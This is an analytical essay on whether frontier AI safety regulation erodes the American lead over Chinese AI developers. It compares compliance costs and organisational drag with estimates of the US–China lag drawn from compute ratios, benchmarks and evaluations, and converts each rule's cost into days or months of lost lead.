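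DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a safety framework. American state laws would be hard to enforce against these two or Z.ai. American rules can therefore stop American developers from undercutting each other on safety, but do much less to stop Chinese developers from undercutting them.

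## Organisational drag and the record of other regulated industries

Rohit Krishnan argues in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that safety rules slow down the whole company, an effect that a budget for testers, lawyers and auditors leaves out. He is replying to Scott Alexander's estimate that safety rules add 1% to 2% to training costs. Krishnan says no organisation can separate safety work from the rest of what it does, because evaluators and lawyers need other people's time and decisions. As a result, he argues, the company tries fewer ideas in a month. He thinks this loss of speed matters a great deal, especially if AI systems start to improve themselves.

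Krishnan uses Facebook as an example. He estimates that its legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, twice as many as before the pandemic. The department makes up 2.5% of the staff and probably a similar share of the costs, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than that. He concedes that it may prevent enough trouble to be worth it, as Facebook presumably believes. He also doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire would be keen on more compliance.

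The example shows how large Facebook's legal department is, but not how much regulation slows the company down. The department's lawyers also negotiate contracts and fight lawsuits, which they would do without any regulator.

Alexander replied that his 1% estimate in Astral Codex Ten already included complexity, personnel and delay, so raising it for coordination would count the same thing twice. Krishnan accepted 1% to 2% as a reasonable insider's view of the extra cost, but argued that friction limits speed rather than acting like a tax.

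The distinction matters because a developer can offset a compliance tax of 1% of its budget by raising 1% more from investors. But if its researchers have to wait for approval, more money won't necessarily shorten the wait.

### Measuring drag inside a developer

Neither man measured drag inside an AI company. It would take three numbers: the share of experiments that need approval (*a*), the average wait (*w*) and the normal length of an experiment (*c*). If researchers can do nothing else while they wait, the loss in a year is

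months lost = 12 × *d* ÷ (1 + *d*), where *d* = *a* × *w* ÷ *c*

The table uses invented waits for experiments that normally take five working days.

| Share needing approval | Wait | Progress lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days | 0.2 months |
| 5% | 10 days | 1.1 months |
| 25% | 2 days | 1.1 months |
| 100% | 2 days | 3.4 months |

These are upper limits for the given waits, since most researchers have other work to do in the meantime. But they show how Krishnan could be right about a badly run company. With a two-day check on every experiment, it would lose more than three months a year, and almost none of that loss would appear in the compliance budget.

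The American state laws don't require approval for experiments. They could cause this kind of drag only if a company's own lawyers started to demand sign-offs, perhaps because they feared the company would break a promise in its safety framework.

Developers could settle much of the argument with records they may already have. Approval software usually logs when someone asks for permission and when the answer comes. Developers could also ask staff what share of their research time goes on compliance. Comparing the months before and after California's law took effect in January 2026 would help too, although that summer's security incidents would make the later months hard to interpret.

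So far the evidence from staff is anecdotal. Alexander relied on unnamed employees, and the delays OpenAI reported in August 2026 came from its own new security standards, not from a law. A commenter on Krishnan's essay said that many of the strong researchers they knew had moved to Anthropic, including some who had never followed AI safety. The commenter doubted that a company opposed to caution would have any real advantage in recruiting. One person's acquaintances are a poor sample, but Krishnan offers no data on hiring either.

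### The share of wages that goes on compliance

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2024) estimates the share of their wage bills that firms across the American economy spent on regulatory compliance between 2002 and 2014. It combines descriptions of the tasks in each occupation with a federal wage survey of about 1.2 million workplaces to calculate what firms paid for regulatory tasks. The average share was 1.34% on the strictest definition and 3.33% on a broad one that includes tax compliance. Equipment added about a fifth to the cost.

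Facebook's 2.5% falls inside that range. For a hypothetical developer with 3,000 equally paid employees, the range equals 40 to 100 people. Miles Brundage expected the European code of practice to require three extra staff, which would add 0.1% to that developer's headcount.

The compliance burden rises with firm size and then falls. Firms with around 500 employees spend a share of their wages on compliance that is about 47% higher than the smallest firms' share and 18% higher than the largest firms'. Small firms are exempt from many rules, while large ones can give the work to specialists. The leading AI developers have thousands of employees, so they should be able to use specialists too.

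The study doesn't address Krishnan's argument, however, because it counts the people who do compliance work but not those who wait for them. Trebbi and colleagues also exclude the cost of setting up a compliance system and the investments that firms abandon because of regulatory risk.

### When the loss exceeds the compliance bill

Two bodies of research do measure the effects of regulation outside the compliance department. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and take on other labour duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used patents to study how firms behaved near that threshold.

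The share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below 50 employees, where firms seem reluctant to grow. The economists also found that when demand in a firm's export markets rises for reasons outside its control, the firm normally innovates more, but firms just under the threshold responded much less.

Using a model fitted to these patterns, they estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation in France by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The rules reduced incremental patents but not radical ones. This is only slightly reassuring for AI, because a large part of its progress comes from many small improvements in efficiency.

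Most of the French loss came from firms above a certain size innovating less, because in the model the burden takes a share of whatever they gain by growing. Under the frontier laws, by contrast, most of a developer's compliance costs stay the same if it doubles in size after passing $500 million in revenue. The threshold could still discourage a company just below it from growing, but the minimal programme of $1.4 million a year would be only 0.3% of that company's revenue.

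American clean-air rules also caused a loss well above their direct cost. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews studies of the effects of environmental rules. The largest study of factories used 1.2 million observations from 1972 to 1993 to compare counties under strict federal air rules with the rest. It found that productivity at polluting plants in the strict counties fell by 4.8%. For comparison, paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries each spent about 1% of turnover on environmental compliance in 2005.

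The two figures cover different years and plants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a loss of perhaps five times the cost of compliance. The French loss was about twice the equivalent tax. Krishnan is therefore right that direct costs can understate the damage. But Alexander had already multiplied his direct cost by ten, a larger multiple than either study supports.

Almost all of the 4.8% loss came in the first year of strict regulation, which Dechezleprêtre and Sato read as a sign that the effect was short-lived. Oil refineries around Los Angeles also lost productivity at first, then overtook refineries elsewhere within a few years. A study of 60,000 companies in 23 countries found no permanent effect on productivity growth, and the most productive companies gained most from stricter rules. If AI developers adapted similarly, they would lose some time to drag in the first year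 or two, but the loss would not keep growing.

The effects on foreign competition were small too. In data for 42 countries, a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two trading partners raised imports by 0.2%. The effect was largest in energy-intensive industries such as steel and cement. For most companies, transport costs, worker quality and closeness to customers mattered far more than environmental rules.

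When American paper mills invested more in reducing pollution, they invested less in improving productivity. Anthropic's transfer of dozens of technical staff to safety work could have a similar effect, although other studies found that environmental innovation added to other innovation instead of replacing it.

### Apps and investment under European privacy law

Larger effects appear in research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%. Nobody could tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost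 as much.

That last result is relevant to Krishnan's argument about speed. If drag makes a laboratory run 5% fewer experiments, and nobody knows beforehand which will work, the laboratory should expect to have about 5% fewer successes.

The app figures probably exaggerate the law's effect. The law covered any app that handled Europeans' data, wherever the developer was based, so the economists had difficulty finding unaffected apps for comparison. Google was also removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store around that time, and the number of apps in Apple's store did not drop in the same way. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Janßen and colleagues note that the survey reached only developers still in business, so it tends to understate the effect.

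Research on investment has a better comparison group. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a working paper, compares the change in funding for industries that depend heavily on data with the change for other industries, then compares that difference in Europe with the difference in the United States. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-dependent industries, relative to the comparison groups. Some of that money may have gone to other start-ups.

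*Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, a literature review, concludes that most studies of the GDPR found harm to firms. It warns that uneven enforcement and the lack of unaffected firms to compare against make the size of the harm hard to measure.

### Which industries resemble frontier AI

A rule affects international competition only where it treats rivals differently. How it does so varies widely between these industries.

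| Rule | Whom it covers | Permission needed first | Whether foreign rivals face it |
|---|---|---|---|
| French labour rules | Firms with 50 or more employees | No | Only for staff in France |
| GDPR | Anyone handling Europeans' personal data | Rarely | Yes, if they serve Europeans |
| American clean-air rules | Polluting plants, especially in counties with dirty air | Often, for new plants | No |
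| American drug approval | Every new drug | Yes | Yes, if they sell in America |
| State frontier AI laws | Five to eight developers | No | On paper |

The GDPR is the worst match for the frontier laws, because much of its cost fell on small developers and start-ups. A one-person app business may close rather than pay for legal advice, but OpenAI will not stop training models just because it has to publish a safety framework. The clean-air rules are a closer match, since they impose costs on large domestic plants and none on factories abroad. But a steelworks that loses some productivity can keep selling steel for decades, whereas a delay of a few months could matter in AI.

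Pharmaceuticals and aviation would be better guides if the United States adopted licensing. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard new drug application within ten months of accepting it, and on a priority application within six. The clinical trials beforehand usually take years. Certifying a new type of airliner commonly takes five years or more. Even a ten-month review could last longer than the American lead, which Dario Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months.

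Most of that time goes into trials and test flights, some of which a careful company would run without a regulator. A drug company can work on its next product while it waits, and an AI developer could do the same if the licence covered only release. A licence to train would be far more restrictive. Foreign companies must pass the same checks before they sell medicines or aircraft in America, but a Chinese developer needs no American permission to train a model in China.

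### Whether rules accumulate

Krishnan also argues that regulation ratchets up because sensible first rules create an apparatus that then expands. He cites finance after 2008, aviation after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the Food and Drug Administration. Alexander partly agrees, since he expects activists who win small demands to make larger ones.

Across the economy, the compliance burden has grown slowly. According to NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*, the share of wages spent on compliance rose between 2002 and 2014 by 0.1 percentage points on the strict definition and 0.3 on the broad one. That period includes the new financial rules introduced after 2008. An average can hide a sharp rise in one industry, so banks may well have had the experience Krishnan describes.

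The frontier bills of 2024 to 2026 mostly became weaker before they passed, with the Illinois audit as the main exception. This doesn't disprove the ratchet, which concerns what happens after a law exists. The record on that is short and mixed. Each new state law has added something to California's, such as New York's shorter deadline for incident reports and the Illinois audit. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add duties to a law less than a year old. But Colorado replaced its broad AI act with a lighter one before developers had much time to adapt to it, which is inconsistent with a strict ratchet.

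Two of Krishnan's three examples followed disasters. Astral Codex Ten uses aviation after 2001 to argue the opposite, that modest rules now could prevent an overreaction later. Alexander thinks such rules would probably be worth it if they halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe and added 1% to the cost of training, but he gives no evidence that they would halve the risk.

### Conflicting state laws

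Rules can also accumulate across states. Krishnan lists Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, a Washington measure on digital likenesses, California's requirement to disclose training data and a Utah rule that chatbots identify themselves. Each requires different compliance work. Only California's directly concerns how a developer trains its models, so most of this work would fall on product teams and the businesses that use AI.

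The main duties in the three frontier laws differ but do not conflict. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and an audit done for Illinois breaks no rule in New York. A large company can therefore build one compliance programme around the strictest version of each duty, which avoids much of the cost of complying with each new law separately.

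Even fifty separate laws would cost a leading developer little in salaries. One extra compliance employee per state, at $500,000 each, comes to $25 million a year, or 0.2% of what Anthropic was spending on research computing in early 2026. Delays could be a bigger problem. If each state's rules required a separate three-day legal sign-off before a release, the reviews would delay the model by three days if lawyers did them all at once, or 150 days if they did them one after another.

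## How large the American lead is

Recent estimates of the American lead run from about a year to almost nothing. Amodei puts it at 6 to 12 months. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, put it at 6 to 9 months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* cites a July report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

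Some of this disagreement arises because people measure different things. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander divides the race into computing power, models and the use of AI in the economy, which he calls applications. For example, the United States could have ten times as many chips as China but models only half a year ahead, while Chinese factories benefited more from AI than American ones. Only a lead in models is measured directly in months. A lead in chips has to be converted into months, and there is no common unit for applications.

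### Computing power

Estimates of how much more computing power America already has differ by a factor of three:

- about 5 times China's, from a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025 that Just Security cites, which gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14%
- 10 times, from Alexander's essay of late 2025
- 16 times, from a newer estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), as reported in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

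IFP's figure is more relevant to training frontier models than the Federal Reserve's, because IFP compared the leading developers on each side and counted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, while the Federal Reserve compared whole countries.

Developers are buying chips so fast that a year's additions can change these ratios. Late in 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips and nobody smuggled any. Alexander reports that smuggling at the usual rate would cut this to 10 times as much.

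Legal chip sales to China would cut the American lead further. The B30A is a scaled-down version of Nvidia's best chip, designed for the Chinese market. IFP calculated that a training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from the full version. If Nvidia sold B30As to China, the United States would add less than 4 times as much new computing power as China. If other American companies sold comparable chips too, China could add 1.1 times as much as the United States. Alexander's estimate of "about 2x" falls between those two cases.

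These ratios can be turned into months with another IFP estimate, that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same time, each is worth 3.25 months:

months = 3.25 × log₂(ratio)

| Chip policy in 2026 | American additions relative to China's | Lead that ratio would support |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 times | 16 months |
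| No exports, usual smuggling | 10 times | 11 months |
| B30A sales | Under 4 times | Under 6.5 months |
| Large exports, as Alexander summarises them | About 2 times | 3 months |
| Most aggressive exports | China 1.1 times ahead | China ahead by about two weeks |

The last column is calculated as if each ratio lasted long enough to apply to the whole stock of chips, and it leaves out anything China gains by copying. Alexander's own conversion gives the United States a longer lead, because he equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years.

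In a later analysis, the Institute for Progress estimated that without chip exports or smuggling to China, the American advantage would be 21-fold to 49-fold, depending on the number format used to rate Nvidia's newest chips.

### Exports and smuggling since then

None of these scenarios quite came true. In January 2026, the Trump administration issued rules allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, an older chip that still has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that IFP expected China to buy more than 2 million chips in a year if America lifted all restrictions. But Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying, to protect the Chinese chip industry.

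80,000 Hours describes other ways Chinese companies got American computing. They bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for games and design and fall just below the export limits. One smuggling network moved or tried to move at least $160 million of chips, some relabelled with a made-up brand. The largest channel was renting, because the rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from using the same chips in foreign data centres. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to use about 300 rented servers, bringing suitcases full of hard drives that held training data.

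Enforcement seems to work. After Malaysia began to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The Commerce Department has since also tightened the rules on renting to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes reports from November that Asian data centres have spare computing capacity and that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has postponed releases. On 16 November, Washington said it would further restrict China's access to chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

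China can train large models on its own hardware, but making enough of that hardware is harder. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it used only Chinese processors for LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model (Fortune, 2026). However, only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made this year used Chinese memory. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and expects American chips to supply two-thirds of Chinese AI computing by the end of 2027. Chinese developers therefore still depend heavily on American export decisions.

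China's advantages in electricity and engineers could matter over a decade, but they are weak evidence about who will have the better model next year. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power is of little use for AI without chips and memory. As for engineers, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

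### Calculating a lag in months

A lag is the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, for example, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, a lag of 14 months.

Epoch AI applies this idea to its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and calculates how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. Between 2023 and December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. At the end of that period, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

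A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. A measurement made on the day of a big Chinese release will be much lower than one made a day earlier.

Another method divides the difference in scores by the speed at which the best models improve. In December 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so China would need

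12 × 9 ÷ 14 ≈ 7.7 months

to reach Gemini's score at that pace. The two methods can diverge. If an American company releases a much better model tomorrow, the difference in points rises at once, but the date on which America passed China's present level stays the same.

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), uses a technique from school testing. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and fits them to the results so that

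ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

where *p* is the model's chance of solving the task. Solving hard tasks therefore raises a model's estimated ability more than solving easy ones. CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.

In a test in April, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's model scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

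### The latest figures for models

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and convinced many people that the lag had nearly disappeared. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the broad text ranking of Arena, a website that compares models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12.

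Government testers were less impressed with Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could build attacks using 41 real software flaws. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

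These results make it hard to argue that China had caught up in every area, though they are compatible with the Arena ranking, since a model can write good web pages and still be poor at hacking. American companies have released stronger models since then. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change to how the index works. The same article attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that chip curbs and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

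The American lead over China is often confused with the smaller gap between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This gap is a close substitute for the American lead because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and leading American models are closed. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the highest-scoring Chinese models of 2025, was closed, and American companies release open-weight models too. Open-weight models also trailed by an average of 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

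The other estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which puts the lead at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to The Decoder. It covers only cyber tasks, and NDTV reports that the institute based it on two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two models are too few, and cyber tasks too narrow, to support a claim about Chinese AI in general.

News reports also state the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Percentage gaps shrink when tests become too easy. In CAISI's April results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on a private programming test DeepSeek scored 44%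 and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Averaging the two tests would indicate very little about how many months separate the models.

### How benchmark lags can mislead

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which makes its measured lag too small. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance, included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on, and found a lag of eight months. Six of those eight months therefore depend on whose tests one trusts, and CAISI's are much harder to prepare for. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks deserve the same caution as DeepSeek's.

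Distillation, or training on an American model's answers, can really improve a Chinese model, but it also hides how far behind its developer would be without it. ChinaTalk reports an IFP estimate that America's advantage in chips should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a similar judgment by Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, that the gap could almost double without distillation.

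IFP had little evidence for the 6.5-month figure, which is close to the difference between the expected lead and the observed one, so it could include the effects of other causes. Chinese companies also learn from published research, and can buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies do. Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that such borrowing could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would make further progress in that time.

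Anthropic argues that America and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in export controls and stopped distillation. The lower end of that range is consistent with IFP's calculations. However, Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, and it concedes that distillers will find ways around its latest defences.

Benchmarks can also make the lag look too large, because they miss any model that a Chinese company keeps to itself. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by downloading their weights, so it could not have noticed a better private model. But American companies hold models back too, and what matters is the difference between the two:

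internal lag = public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Suppose the public lag is seven months, an American developer holds its model for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and a Chinese developer holds its model for one. The internal lag is then ten months. ChinaTalk's author cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out, and adds two months to the public lag to estimate an internal lag of about nine months. The two months are his guess, which nobody outside the companies can check.

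For anyone worried that AI will speed up AI research, the internal lag matters more, since developers can use unreleased models in that research. The public lag matters more for customers and for anyone worried about what criminals can download.

### Use in factories and businesses

Alexander expects China to do best in applications, especially those involving hardware, because it already leads in most advanced manufacturing. Robots are the clearest evidence. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, more than half the world total and over eight times as many as in the United States. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI, so the count is better evidence of where AI could spread quickly than of where it already has.

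The Chinese government encourages companies to distil large models into small, cheap ones for manufacturing, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported by The Straits Times. A factory that inspects parts doesn't need the world's best model. But Qian warns that outsiders often mistake Chinese policy documents for evidence of results.

Chinese models have also found customers in America, mainly because of price. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase use them on local servers, and Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. Building the site cost $11.91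 with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. It cost $4.35 with OpenAI's cheaper model, so the price advantage isn't exclusively Chinese.

American developers are far ahead in revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A free model can be widely used without earning its developer the money to buy the next generation of chips.

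Rules on frontier developers barely affect the adoption of AI, because they don't apply to a car factory that installs robots or a hospital that buys software. If a release were delayed, businesses would have to wait for the newest model but could keep using the previous one.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Value | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National share of high-end computing | US 74%, China 14% | October 2025 | Includes chips that don't train frontier models |
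| Computing available to leading developers, ChinaTalk citing IFP | US 16 times ahead | 2026 | Depends on estimates of smuggled and rented chips |
| Computing added in a year, Institute for Progress | From US 31 times ahead to China 1.1 times ahead | Scenarios for 2026 | Forecasts, and actual policy matched none of them |
| Lag on the ECI, Epoch AI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | 2023 to December 2025 | Misses the models of 2026 |
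| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | 8 months | April 2026 | One model, since overtaken |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks | July 2026 | Predates Kimi K3 |
| GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5, Tom's Hardware citing Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | Autumn 2026 | Second-hand, and compares one pair of models |
| Open-weight against closed models, Epoch AI | 4 months | Since January 2026 | Does not compare countries |
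| UK AI Security Institute, cited by The Decoder | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 | Two models, cyber tasks only |
| Performance gap, ChinaTechNews and China Daily | 6%, then about 3% | June and October 2026 | Percentages don't convert into months |
| Internal models, ChinaTalk | About 9 months | December 2026 | Adds a guess to the public lag |
| Lead without distillation, ChinaTalk citing IFP | About 13 months | 2026 | Hypothetical, with little evidence behind it |
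| New industrial robots | China over 8 times ahead | 2024 | Counts machines, most of which use little AI |

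## Converting costs into lost lead, rule by rule

To compare a compliance bill with a lead in months, one has to know how much progress the money would otherwise have bought. The growth of computing power gives a rough answer. Suppose that the compute used to train frontier models multiplies by *g* every year, and that a rule makes compute dearer by a share *c*. A developer with a fixed budget can then afford only 1/(1 + *c*) as much. It has to wait for growth to make up the difference, which takes

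years lost = ln(1 + *c*) ÷ ln *g*

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to research that RAND cites. Anthropic's spending on research computing also rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. With *g* = 5, a 10% rise in cost sets a developer back by

ln 1.1 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.059 years

or 22 days. The formula also turns a lead in compute into time. A tenfold lead is worth ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months, near the middle of the one to two years that Alexander assumes in Astral Codex Ten.

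| Yearly growth (*g*) | Basis | 1% dearer | 2% dearer | 10% dearer | 25% dearer | Tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slower growth, assumed | 3.3 days | 6.6 days | 32 days | 74 days | 25 months |
| 5 | Training compute | 2.3 days | 4.5 days | 22 days | 51 days | 17 months |
| 13 | IFP's rate | 1.4 days | 2.8 days | 14 days | 32 days | 11 months |
| 15 | Compute and better algorithms | 1.3 days | 2.7 days | 13 days | 30 days | 10 months |

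ChinaTalk reported an estimate that a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth about 13 months, which implies the 13-fold yearly rate. When the field moves faster, a developer makes up lost ground sooner, so the same percentage cost delays it less. The last two rows count better algorithms as extra compute, which assumes that researchers keep finding them at the same rate on a smaller budget. This assumption is optimistic, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The calculations below use *g* = 5.

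They also assume that the budget is fixed, that compute drives progress and that China's pace doesn't change. If investors cover the extra cost, the spending doesn't reduce the developer's lead. If progress depends more on researchers' time than on chips, the formula overstates the harm from spending and leaves out the harm from waiting.

In early 2026, Anthropic was spending $11.9 billion a year on research computing. For a company spending that much, each $1 million of yearly compliance cost converts to about 27 minutes of lost lead. The minimal programme under the state laws costs $1.4 million, which converts to 38 minutes. The most expensive programme of testing and audits costs $79 million, which converts to a day and a half.

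Alexander's worst case, in which rules double the cost of training, still leaves the United States with a fivefold advantage in compute. But that doubling takes 5.2 months off the lead, which is more than the shortest lag Epoch AI has recorded between American and Chinese models (four months) and most of the average lag (seven months).

### Delays that happen once and delays that add up

A single two-week delay uses up about 12% of a four-month lead. If a rule delays every later model by two weeks as well, the total loss is still two weeks, because the time between models stays the same. Slower progress, by contrast, takes more of the lead every month:

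lead after *t* months = *L* − *D* − *s* × *t*

Here *L* is the lead at the start, *D* is the constant delay and *s* is the share of speed lost. A 5% slowdown shortens the lead by 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months over two years and by three months over five years.

A lasting rise in the price of compute acts like a constant delay, even though the developer pays the higher price every year. The developer always has a little less compute than it would have had, but its compute still grows fivefold a year.

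A wait before researchers may use a new model can do more damage. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models the speed of AI progress, simulated such waits, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the effect on two milestones:

| Wait before a model may help with AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
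|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The second milestone slips by about twice as much as the first, presumably because each model helps to build the next, so every late start delays the one after it. A constant delay would move both milestones by the same amount. These figures are medians from wide distributions. The simulation starts the longer wait in January 2027 and applies it to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

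### One company or all of them

The national lead belongs to whichever American developer is ahead. If the leader stops for *p* months and the next American company is *k* months behind, the country loses whichever of the two is smaller:

national loss = min(*p*, *k*)

If the leading American developer pauses for six weeks while an American rival two weeks behind keeps working, the rival takes the lead after two weeks. The national lead is then only two weeks shorter than it would have been. A rule that stopped both companies for six weeks would shorten it by the full six weeks.

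Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay probably shortened the US lead by even less than this suggests. In Lifland's simulation, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by two to three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

### The rules compared

The table applies both conversions to a leading developer. "Measured" prices and durations were observed, "estimated" ones were calculated from partial data, and "assumed" ones were chosen for illustration. Every conversion from money also depends on two estimates, the $11.9 billion and the fivefold growth. The table counts release delays in full, although researchers may keep working during them.

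| Rule | Low | High | Inputs for the low value | Inputs for the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication duties | 14 minutes | 10 days | One employee at $0.5 million a year (assumed) | Three employees at $3 million in total (assumed); three-day legal sign-off (assumed); a slip that saves a Chinese developer 3% of its compute (assumed) |
| Incident reports | Seconds | 3 days a year | A few hours' work on a short form (assumed) | Ten incidents a year, each stopping a tenth of research for three days (assumed) |
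| Mandatory tests | 11 minutes | 4 weeks | $0.4 million a year (computing prices measured, staff time assumed); no delay (assumed) | $71 million a year (mostly assumed); 27 days, as for GPT-6 Astra (measured, but includes work on safeguards) |
| Annual audit | 13 minutes | 2 hours | $0.46 million (salary measured, team and overheads assumed) | 11 weeks (measured for a similar review); team of eight at doubled pay (assumed) |
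| SL5 security | 8 days | 1 month, then 4 months a year | Building premium of $0.4 billion a year, with the security not yet switched on (assumed) | Premium of $1.7 billion a year (assumed); all research takes 50% longer (assumed) |
| Licence to release | 1 month | 10 months | 30-day review of each model (assumed) | Ten-month review, the official target for a standard new drug (assumed to apply to AI) |
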